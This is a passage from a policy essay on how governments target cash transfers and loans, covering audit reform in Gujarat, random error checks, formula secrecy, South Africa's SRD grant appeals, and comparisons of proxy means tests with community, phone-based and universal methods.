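The fund's grades matter more now because it is offering larger loans. President Ruto said that nearly one million borrowers with good repayment records qualify for up to 150,000 shillings (Kamau, 2026, *Ruto*). A record of repaying small loans may not predict whether people will repay large ones. One shopkeeper quoted by the Kenya Human Rights Commission said she had to borrow and repay frequently to raise her limit. Borrowing this way raises both a customer's grade and the fund's repayment rate, even if the customer has no use for the money.

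An early test of the grading model is the Bridge Loan, which the fund introduced in December 2024 for its best customers. These loans averaged about 3,900 shillings, compared with 890 for ordinary personal loans. By the following June customers had repaid 4.27 of 5.29 billion shillings, or 81 percent. That is the same share as for the fund's lending as a whole, which includes everyone who defaulted on their first 500 shillings, though the chairman took it as evidence that the model worked. Some of the Bridge Loans were probably not yet due, so the final rate may be higher. The fund could settle whether the model works by publishing repayment rates for each grade and loan size.

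## Independent checks, secrecy and appeals

An outside check can show whether an agency's figures are true, but inspectors may also gain from reporting good news. The risk is greatest when the inspected party chooses and pays the inspector. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers measured how much this arrangement distorts the results and what happens when it changes.

### When polluters choose their auditors

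Gujarat requires factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. A private firm visits three times, samples the air and water, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories hired these firms themselves and paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

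For 2009 and 2010, the researchers and the regulator randomly chose 233 of 473 factories, assigned each one an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges'. The other 240 factories went on choosing their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of factories from both groups.

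The table counts a reading as "just under the limit" if it was between 75 and 100 percent of the legal maximum.

| | Factory chooses auditor | Random auditor, central pay, re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' dust readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

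The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, much as Colombian poverty scores clustered just below 47. Here, the colleges had independently measured the same factories and found that real emissions did not cluster below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems simultaneously and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms.

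A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that factories also polluted less under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, which the regulator was most likely to close or disconnect from the electricity supply. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The estimated effect also depends a good deal on a few extreme readings at the comparison factories, and capping the top 1 percent of readings cuts it to 0.11.

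Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost at 1,300 dollars per factory and the benefit at 7,300. They can't separate the effects of the reform's parts, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, since an auditor could have taken the money and kept inventing readings.

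Factories and auditors could still game the new system. Factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day. The bonus formula averaged the differences across pollutants, so an auditor could offset an understated reading for one pollutant with an overstated one for another. Over time, auditors might also start to collude with the colleges.

A welfare ministry could copy most of this design. It could assign enumerators to towns at random, pay them centrally and have a different team repeat a fifth of the interviews. Roofs and toilets are easy to check again, but tax evasion is harder because two honest inspectors may disagree about a firm's true sales. Random assignment also fails if staff can withhold cases from the draw, as they did in Madagascar's customs. The Gujarat factories had reason to fear an accurate report because the regulator punished the worst offenders.

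India's national government has since issued audit rules that include random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that pollution boards have limited capacity to penalize offenders. Without penalties, more truthful reports may not reduce pollution.

### Checking cases at random

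Most agencies check the cases that look suspicious. This finds more errors per visit, but it doesn't show how common errors are. Suppose software flags 5,000 of 100,000 welfare recipients and half of those are ineligible, while 5 percent of the other 95,000 are ineligible too. An agency that visits only flagged recipients would find an error rate of 50 percent. The true rate is 7.25 percent, and the software missed about two-thirds of the ineligible recipients.

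A random sample avoids this problem because every case has the same chance of selection, whatever its score. If an office draws n cases from a register of N, each has a chance of n/N, so

expected share of errors in the sample = (1/n) × (n/N) × errors in the register = errors in the register / N

This is the true error rate. A small sample may miss it by chance, but it has no tendency to be too high or too low. The number of cases needed for 95 percent confidence is

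n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected error rate and d the margin of error. For a rate of 10 percent and a margin of two percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004, or about 865 cases. A margin of one point needs four times as many. The size of the register hardly matters, so 865 cases will do for two million families or twenty million. But a ministry that wants equally precise rates for each of ten regions needs 865 in every region.

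*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) gives a median cost of 13 dollars per household, adjusted for local prices, for the short surveys used in proxy means tests. At that price, 865 visits cost about 11,200 dollars, equal to 112 of the 100-dollar transfers in the paper's simulated programme. These visits show only whether the recorded answers are correct. To find out how often the formula misjudges families who answer honestly, enumerators must measure consumption, which takes much longer.

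Exclusion errors are more expensive to measure, because the sample must include families whom the programme refused or never registered. The median registry covers only 21 percent of a country's households, according to a review that Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite. If a programme misses 40 percent of the poor, and a fifth of all households are poor, estimating the exclusion rate to within two percentage points takes a sample of about 2,300 poor households. To find that many, enumerators would have to measure consumption in about 11,500 households.

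An agency can spoil a random check by failing to reach awkward cases. If staff visit 900 of 1,000 sampled families and find 90 ineligible, they will report an error rate of 10 percent. The true rate for the sample could be from 9 to 19 percent, depending on how many of the other 100 families are ineligible. It helps if someone outside the agency draws the sample and sends a second team to find the families who were missed.

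### Whether to publish the formula

The best argument for secrecy is that people game a formula they understand, and the standard rules in the Nairobi phone experiment became less accurate once published. But the analysts who fit a secret formula and the programmers who install it know the weights, and they can pass them on or sell them. In Colombia, the municipal officials best placed to alter the records were among the first to learn the formula.

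A formula is also hard to keep secret when the system gives each applicant a number. In the invented formula used earlier to explain proxy means tests, a family owed 381 shillings a month with an iron-sheet roof and 489 with a tiled one. The natural logarithm of 489/381 is 0.25, the weight on a tiled roof. Anyone who can fill in the form twice, or compare bills with a neighbour whose answers differ in one respect, can work out a weight this way. Charging by income band, as Kenya's health authority says it does, hides the smaller differences. A programme that answers only yes or no reveals less.

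Applicants need some disclosure to contest a decision, and how much they need depends on the error. A family wrongly recorded as owning a car needs to see that entry in its file. If every entry is right but the formula overestimates the family's income, seeing the file won't help. The family needs to know how the formula works, and an official must have the power to overrule it.

Disclosure also lets outsiders find errors that no applicant could see in her own bill. After Kenya's health authority disclosed its variables, Lighthouse Reports could test the reconstructed model on different groups. Poor households made up mostly of women were more likely to be misclassified as not poor, even though households with more women were generally less likely to be poor.

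Secrecy probably protects a phone-based score better than a welfare formula. In Nairobi, people who saw only the target often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction, whereas Indonesian families guessed unaided that a television would count against them. A welfare ministry could reasonably show every family its recorded answers and publish the list of variables straight away. It could give the weights to independent researchers at the same time and to the public after registration closes. Insiders could still leak the weights, but outsiders would no longer have to rebuild the model to test it.

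### Inputs that are hard to fake

A formula is safer to publish if applicants can't easily change its inputs. A family that could deny owning a television can't hide the size or location of its house from a satellite. Dakar's property formula even became more accurate without the features that field staff had recorded, because many of their entries were wrong.

Welfare programmes lose more by relying on such inputs, because satellite images don't distinguish a landlord from the tenant in his back room. Choosing recipients purely by location would raise the cost of reducing poverty by an estimated 45 percent. Satellite maps also tend to overestimate rural wealth, so a programme using them could turn away poor rural families who had answered every question honestly.

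Bank records are hard to fake too, but they can measure the wrong thing. South Africa uses them to decide who gets its Social Relief of Distress grant, which began in May 2020 and now pays 370 rand a month to adults with little or no income. The social security agency applies fixed rules, without prediction or optimization. It looks applicants up in tax, unemployment insurance and student aid databases, asks their banks how much money came in that month, and refuses anyone who received more than 624 rand.

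In January 2025 a High Court judge found the checks unlawful. Twala (2025) explains in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* that the bank check counts every deposit as income, including money that an applicant is holding for somebody else. For example, if a mother earns 1,000 rand and sends 700 of it to her unemployed daughter to buy food for them both, the check records a total income of 1,700 rand, although they have only 1,000 between them, and the daughter is over the limit. The check also misses cash that is never deposited, so a trader who is paid in cash and doesn't bank it can pass.

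The government also failed to keep the databases up to date. The campaigners who brought the case cited a 2021 report by SALDRU, a South African research unit, which said the unemployment data were one to two years old. The report estimated, partly from discussions with officials, that the system was wrongly rejecting about 35 percent of eligible applicants, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. Checking a random sample of refusals would give better evidence.

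The Treasury replied that no other method could prove individual income as reliably, and that a grant on this scale needed protection against fraud. Twala concluded that the state was also using the checks to save money, since it accepted that some 18.3 million people had too little to live on but had budgeted for only 10.5 million. If he is right, the agency had less reason to correct wrongful refusals, because each refusal helped it stay within budget.

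### Who appeals, and how often they win

An appeal can correct such errors only if it considers something the original check did not. From August 2021, South African applicants had to appeal electronically and could not submit new evidence, so the daughter in the example could not have sent a letter to explain the 700 rand. According to allAfrica, the High Court found that appeals repeated the same flawed checks. The government conceded in court that the process was too narrow.

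The government had approved only about 2 percent of roughly 10 million appeals, according to The Citizen's *SRD grant Sassa turns down 10 million appeals*. The official in charge of appeals credited better data checks and said that most appellants "now realise that even appealing may not yield positive results". Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that campaigners at a later hearing gave a rejection rate of 99 percent and called it a sign that the system was failing.

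The share of appeals that succeed doesn't show how accurate an office's decisions are. Suppose a rural office and a city office each refuse 1,000 families and are wrong about 300 of them. In the countryside, 50 wrongly refused families and 20 correctly refused families appeal. In the city, where a charity helps people with the forms, 250 wrongly refused families and 500 correctly refused families appeal. If the tribunals make no mistakes, families win 71 percent of appeals in the countryside and 33 percent in the city, although the offices are equally accurate. An office that handles appeals only by running the same check again will reject all of them, however many families it wrongly refused.

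In Britain, by contrast, claimants won 60 percent of social security appeals in the first three months of 2026, according to Benefits and Work's *Appeal waiting times rise to eight months as backlog builds*. A very low success rate is therefore not inevitable, although the British figure doesn't mean that 60 percent of all decisions there are wrong.

People who are wrongly refused may not appeal. In Telangana, only about a quarter of the families who had lost their food cards applied for the field checks that India's Supreme Court ordered. Twala found that many poor South Africans have no smartphone or internet access, which would keep them from appealing online as well as from getting the grant. People also appeal more when they expect to gain, as Georgian families just above the eligibility threshold did by asking for new interviews.

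Proper appeals are expensive. At 20 minutes each, 10 million appeals a year would need about 1,900 full-time caseworkers. Appeals can also be slow, and British claimants wait around eight months for a decision. It would be cheaper to catch mistakes before they lead to a refusal, by telling applicants which deposit or database entry counts against them and giving them time to explain it. Some applicants would invent explanations, so the agency would need to verify a random sample of the explanations it accepts. It could also review a random sample of all refusals to estimate how many people it turns away by mistake, including those who never appeal.

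South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. The High Court's ruling is suspended until the appeal is decided, so the government can keep using the checks and expand them, Daily Maverick (2026) reports. The Institute for Economic Justice, one of the campaign groups that brought the case, alleges in *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026) that the Treasury is already pressing the agency to apply similar checks to grants for children, disabled people and the elderly.

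The government warns that fraud would rise if the bank and database checks ended at once, and has asked for at least 12 months to respond if it loses, according to GroundUp's *SRD grant increase is “simply unaffordable” says Treasury*. That is a reason to replace the checks gradually, but not to refuse applicants' evidence. The agency could keep asking banks about deposits and still let a woman show that the 700 rand in her account was her mother's wages.

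## Proxy scores compared with community selection, self-selection and universal benefits

Random checks and appeals make a scoring system safer, but a government could also rely less on scores, or do without them, by letting neighbours decide who is poor, requiring people to apply, or paying everyone the same amount. Indonesia had good reason to try an alternative. The World Bank estimated that the country's emergency cash programme missed 47 percent of the poor in 2005 and 2006 and paid 45 percent of its money to people who weren't poor. More than 2,000 village officials refused to take part because of anger over the lists.

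### Neighbours as judges

In *Targeting the Poor* (2012), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues describe an experiment in 640 Indonesian villages. They picked one neighbourhood in each village, averaging 54 households, and randomly assigned it one of three methods for choosing who would get a one-time payment of about $3.

In the first group, enumerators recorded 49 facts about each household, and a proxy means test with an average R-squared of 0.48 used them to rank the households. In the second, residents ranked families at a meeting. A facilitator drew cards with families' names from a shuffled pile and asked which of two families was better off, until every card had a position on a string hung across the room, from "poorest" to "most well-off". The third group used a hybrid method. Residents ranked every family at a meeting, and enumerators then scored only the lowest-ranked families, one and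 a half times as many as there were places for beneficiaries.

About 30 percent of households received the money under each method. The researchers compared the lists with consumption data from an earlier survey, using a poverty line of about two dollars a day, adjusted for local prices.

| | Formula | Community | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All households wrongly classified | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Non-poor households included | 18% | 23% | 22% |
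| Poor households excluded | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Poorest half of the poor excluded | 48% | 47% | 47% |
| Cost per village, with residents' time | $153 | $110 | $213 |

The formula was slightly more accurate overall than the meetings, though the evidence for that difference is fairly weak. Most of the meetings' extra mistakes involved families close to the poverty line, and in simulations of a larger programme the three methods reduced poverty by about the same amount. But the design put the formula at a disadvantage by giving each neighbourhood a fixed number of places. A formula can compare families in different villages, which a village meeting can't. If the researchers had used it that way, its advantage over the meetings would have been about 6 percentage points.

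Village leaders might use such meetings to steer money to their relatives. To test this, the researchers limited half the meetings to at most seven people chosen by the neighbourhood head. Error rates were the same as in open meetings. Leaders and their relatives were also much less likely to be listed under community selection than under the formula, whatever their income, which may have been unfair to those who were poor. This is good evidence against favouritism when the payment is three dollars, little more than a day's wage. The national programme paid about ten dollars a month, which gives leaders more reason to favour their relatives.

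Fatigue was a clearer problem. The meetings took an hour and 40 minutes on average. Participants ranked the first families more accurately than the formula did, but became less accurate as they went on.

Alatas and colleagues attribute most of the remaining difference to how villagers defined poverty. Villagers knew things about their neighbours' consumption that the formula missed, but they also considered who was able to earn. For example, they ranked widowed households as poorer than others with the same consumption. Judged against consumption data, such a ranking counts as an error even when the villagers intended it.

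Residents preferred community selection to the formula. It brought 60 percent fewer complaints, and neighbourhood heads were 38 percentage points more likely to call the method appropriate. In the household survey, residents rated the hybrid about the same as the formula alone, so community selection seems to lose most of its popularity when a formula can overrule the meeting.

*A Hybrid Approach to Targeting Social Assistance* (2022) suggests another way to combine proxy scores with community selection. Its method fits the formula's weights to village rankings instead of consumption, and can adjust for favouritism by local elites. The formula then predicts whom villagers consider poor, and officials can still check each family's traits.

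### Making people apply

In a later experiment, reported in *Self-Targeting*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues kept the proxy means test but changed who took it. They compared two ways of enrolling people in Indonesia's conditional cash transfer programme. In villages with automatic screening, officials listed families who had received similar benefits before or whom local leaders thought eligible, and enumerators visited them, according to J-PAL's *Improving Targeting of a Conditional Cash Transfer Program in Indonesia*. In the other villages, people had to travel to a registration site to apply.

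Where people had to apply, recipients' consumption was 13 percent lower and the very poorest households were twice as likely to receive the benefit, according to working paper results quoted in the blog post *a simple way to improve targeting of* (2012). In *Targeting the poor*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues add that requiring people to apply cost less to administer.

A small cost is enough to keep many better-off families away because they expect to fail the test. A family applies if

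chance of passing × value of the benefit > cost of applying

Suppose the journey and the queue cost a family three dollars and the benefit is worth 100 dollars. A family that thinks it has a one in ten chance of qualifying expects to gain ten dollars and applies, while a family that puts its chance at one in fifty expects to gain only two and stays at home. If non-poor families stay at home for this reason, the formula can wrongly accept fewer of them. The researchers' model of who applied supports this explanation, but making the application more burdensome did not improve targeting further.

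Some of the benefit for the poorest probably came from replacing the officials' list, since a family missing from that list had no chance under automatic screening. Self-selection also still depends on people believing in the test, because a family that thinks it can hide its television will rate its chances higher and make the journey. Applying can be easy for most people but too difficult for someone who can't walk or, where applications are online, has no phone.

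### Phone records in Togo and Bangladesh

Phone records let a government screen people without visiting them. During the pandemic, Togo's emergency cash programme, Novissi, used a machine-learning model to predict from these records which phone users were poor. The review *Poverty Mapping* (2026) reports that this worked substantially better than conventional geographic targeting.

How much phone-based targeting improves on geographic targeting depends on how small an area officials can select. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* repeats the comparison with national survey data from Togo. Phone records identified 50 percent of the poorest 29 percent of households, compared with 48 percent for selecting the poorest cantons and 63 percent for a proxy means test. The data left out households without a matching phone number, which makes phone targeting look better than it would be in practice.

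Speed is a stronger argument for targeting with phone data in an emergency. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022), a study of Afghanistan, reports that a phone model takes a few weeks to train, whereas a proxy means test typically takes many months to set up. It also warns that the method loses much of its value where few people own phones.

The Bangladesh part of *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* is the first direct comparison of phone records, a proxy means test and community meetings. In 2023 the charity GiveDirectly gave 22,000 households in Cox's Bazar district about 300 dollars each, aiming to reach the poorest 21 percent. The researchers measured consumption in about 5,000 households, obtained phone records from all four operators with people's consent, and had 12 to 25 residents in each of 180 neighbourhoods choose their poorest neighbours.

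| Method | Share of the poorest 21% identified | Cost per extra household screened | Share of possible welfare gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 52% | $1.25 | 58.5% |
| Phone records | 32% | about zero | 45.1% |
| Community meeting | 26% | $2.33 | 38.8% |
| Lottery | 21% | – | 32.6% |

The community meetings did far worse than in Indonesia and barely beat a lottery. Residents again favoured widows and widowers, but that does not fully explain the poor result, because the meetings' choices also matched families' own views of their wealth less well than the formula's did.

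The comparison tested a best case for the formula, because the researchers used fresh data, kept items that applicants could easily fake, and didn't account for gaming. Phone targeting can also be gamed. It tended to select phone owners who made few calls and sent few texts, so a family that learned this could make its calls from a neighbour's phone.

When asked later, people were 35 percentage points more likely to call the meetings fair than the phone-based selection. But they had been told almost nothing about how the phone method worked, and the two programmes paid very different amounts at different times. Findings on acceptance also vary between countries. In an experiment in Niger, people considered a proxy means test more legitimate than community selection.

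### Accuracy and cost under a fixed budget

The last column of the table uses a framework that Rema Hanna and Benjamin Olken developed in 2018 to compare targeted and universal transfers. A government has a budget B, spends C on finding recipients and divides the rest equally among I households, so each receives

b = (B − C) / I

A household that consumes c has a welfare of

c^(1−σ) / (1−σ)

where σ determines how much more a dollar is worth to a poor family. With σ at 3, as in the Bangladesh study, an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to a family with half the consumption. The table shows each method's gain as a share of what free and perfect information would achieve.

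In Bangladesh the formula's accuracy easily justified its cost, which reduced each payment only from 236 to 229 dollars. In Togo, where screening cost an estimated four dollars per household and phone records predicted poverty better, the phone method did slightly better, achieving 68.1 percent of the possible gain compared with 65.7 percent for the formula.

Whether phone targeting or a proxy means test is better depends largely on the budget per household screened. If a proxy means test costs four dollars per household, phone targeting is better at budgets below about 15 dollars with the Bangladesh data and below about 51 dollars with the Togo data. Of 95 countries, 66 had social assistance budgets above both limits and 10 were below both. These figures assume a one-time programme. Using the same survey for several years spreads its cost, but the data become less accurate.

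### Paying everyone instead

Hanna and Olken applied their framework to data from Indonesia and Peru. They concluded that targeted transfers can raise welfare more than universal ones despite targeting errors, because each poor recipient gets much more from the same budget.

An invented example shows when that holds. Of 1,000 households, 200 consume 50 dollars a month and the others 150. The government can pay everyone, the lowest-scoring fifth or the lowest-scoring two-fifths. If the formula has an R-squared of 0.46 and bell-curve errors, paying the lowest-scoring fifth misses 45 percent of the poor, and paying the lowest-scoring two-fifths misses 19 percent. The table gives the total welfare gain with σ at 3, ignoring screening costs and indexed so that the universal payment's gain is 100 in each row.

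| Monthly budget | Pay everyone | Pay a fifth | Pay two-fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 100 | 121 | 135 |
| $40,000 | 100 | 66 | 94 |

With the small budget, paying everyone means ten dollars each, which does little for a poor family, so targeting is better even though it misses many of the poor. With the large budget, targeting would give a fifth of households 200 dollars each. Paying everyone is then better, because the 90 poor families who would get nothing need the money much more than the selected poor families need the last of their 200 dollars.

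The result also depends on how much harm exclusion does. Setting σ to 5 gives more weight to the hardship of the poorest. Paying everyone is then slightly better than paying a fifth, even with the small budget, though paying two-fifths is still the best of the three.

Widening a programme can therefore help more than improving its formula. Raising R-squared from 0.46 to 0.66 would reduce the share of poor families the narrow programme misses from 45 to about 34 percent, while doubling the number of places would reduce it to 19 percent. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues show in a simple model that when a programme reaches few people, a small increase in coverage is worth far more than a similar improvement in prediction. But extra places either cost more money or make each payment smaller.

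All these calculations assume that a dollar adds a dollar to what any family consumes. But some families can invest a large cash transfer much better than others, as Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) found in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, a study of 4,749 eligible Kenyan households. They compared the half they predicted to be most deprived with the partly overlapping half they predicted to benefit most. Without the transfer, the most deprived half consumed 45 percent less per person, but the transfer raised consumption by 64 percent more in the half predicted to benefit most. A programme meant to raise future incomes might therefore choose different families from one meant to prevent hunger.

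### The universalist critique

Stephen Kidd, a development economist, argues that poverty changes too much to predict from the kind of roof or toilet a household has. According to iAfrica, he tested schemes in Indonesia and Rwanda and found error rates of 82 and 90 percent in identifying the intended beneficiaries. The article doesn't explain how he calculated those rates.

The wording suggests that the rates of 82 and 90 percent are exclusion errors, which depend on the number of places as well as the formula. If a programme is meant for the poorest fifth of households but can pay only a twentieth, it misses at least 75 percent of them even with perfect information. If it is meant only for the poorest twentieth and has exactly enough places, a formula with an R-squared of 0.46 still misses about 63 percent. The 82 and 90 percent rates are bad for the people left out, but they don't show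 how much of the error comes from the prediction.

Kidd says that selection by an opaque algorithm "feels like a lottery" and damages trust. The comparison is too harsh if taken literally, since the Bangladesh formula selected 52 percent of the poorest households and a lottery would have selected 21 percent. It is closer to the truth for families just under the poverty line, since the formula in the Indonesian experiment excluded 55 percent of them.

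Mistakes may also harm people who never applied. Yamin cites Indonesian research that linked payments to ineligible households to less participation in community groups and more crime. It found no significant link when eligible households were left out. Unpopular inclusion errors may therefore do social damage that poverty measures don't capture.

### What imperfect prediction adds to the bill

*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* estimates that governments in the 34 countries it covers could achieve their part of the poverty goal for 52 billion dollars a year if they could see every household's consumption. If they instead rely on traits that officials can observe, the cost rises to the 211 billion mentioned earlier.

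Universal payments would cost still more. The study's estimates imply a cost of about 370 billion dollars a year if each country paid everyone the same amount, set just high enough to reduce extreme poverty to 1 percent. Paying everyone the full poverty line of 2.15 dollars a day would cost about 1.1 trillion.

The researchers leave out traits they consider hard to verify, but they don't model how people would respond to the formula. They assume that families answer truthfully and that what a family would consume without the transfer stays the same. Gaming and bribery would raise the real cost of targeting. By a rough calculation, gaming, bribery and extra administration would have to waste about 43 percent of the targeted budget before a universal payment cost no more than targeting.

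Screening costs alone are unlikely to close that gap. In Togo, a household questionnaire would cost about $16 million more than using satellite images but save $272 million in transfers.

The advantage of targeting varies widely between countries. In some of the poorest, a uniform payment costs little more than the best targeted policy because most people are below the poverty line. As a government's target approaches zero poverty, even the best formula comes to resemble a universal benefit, because the government has to pay almost everyone to be sure of reaching the last poor household.
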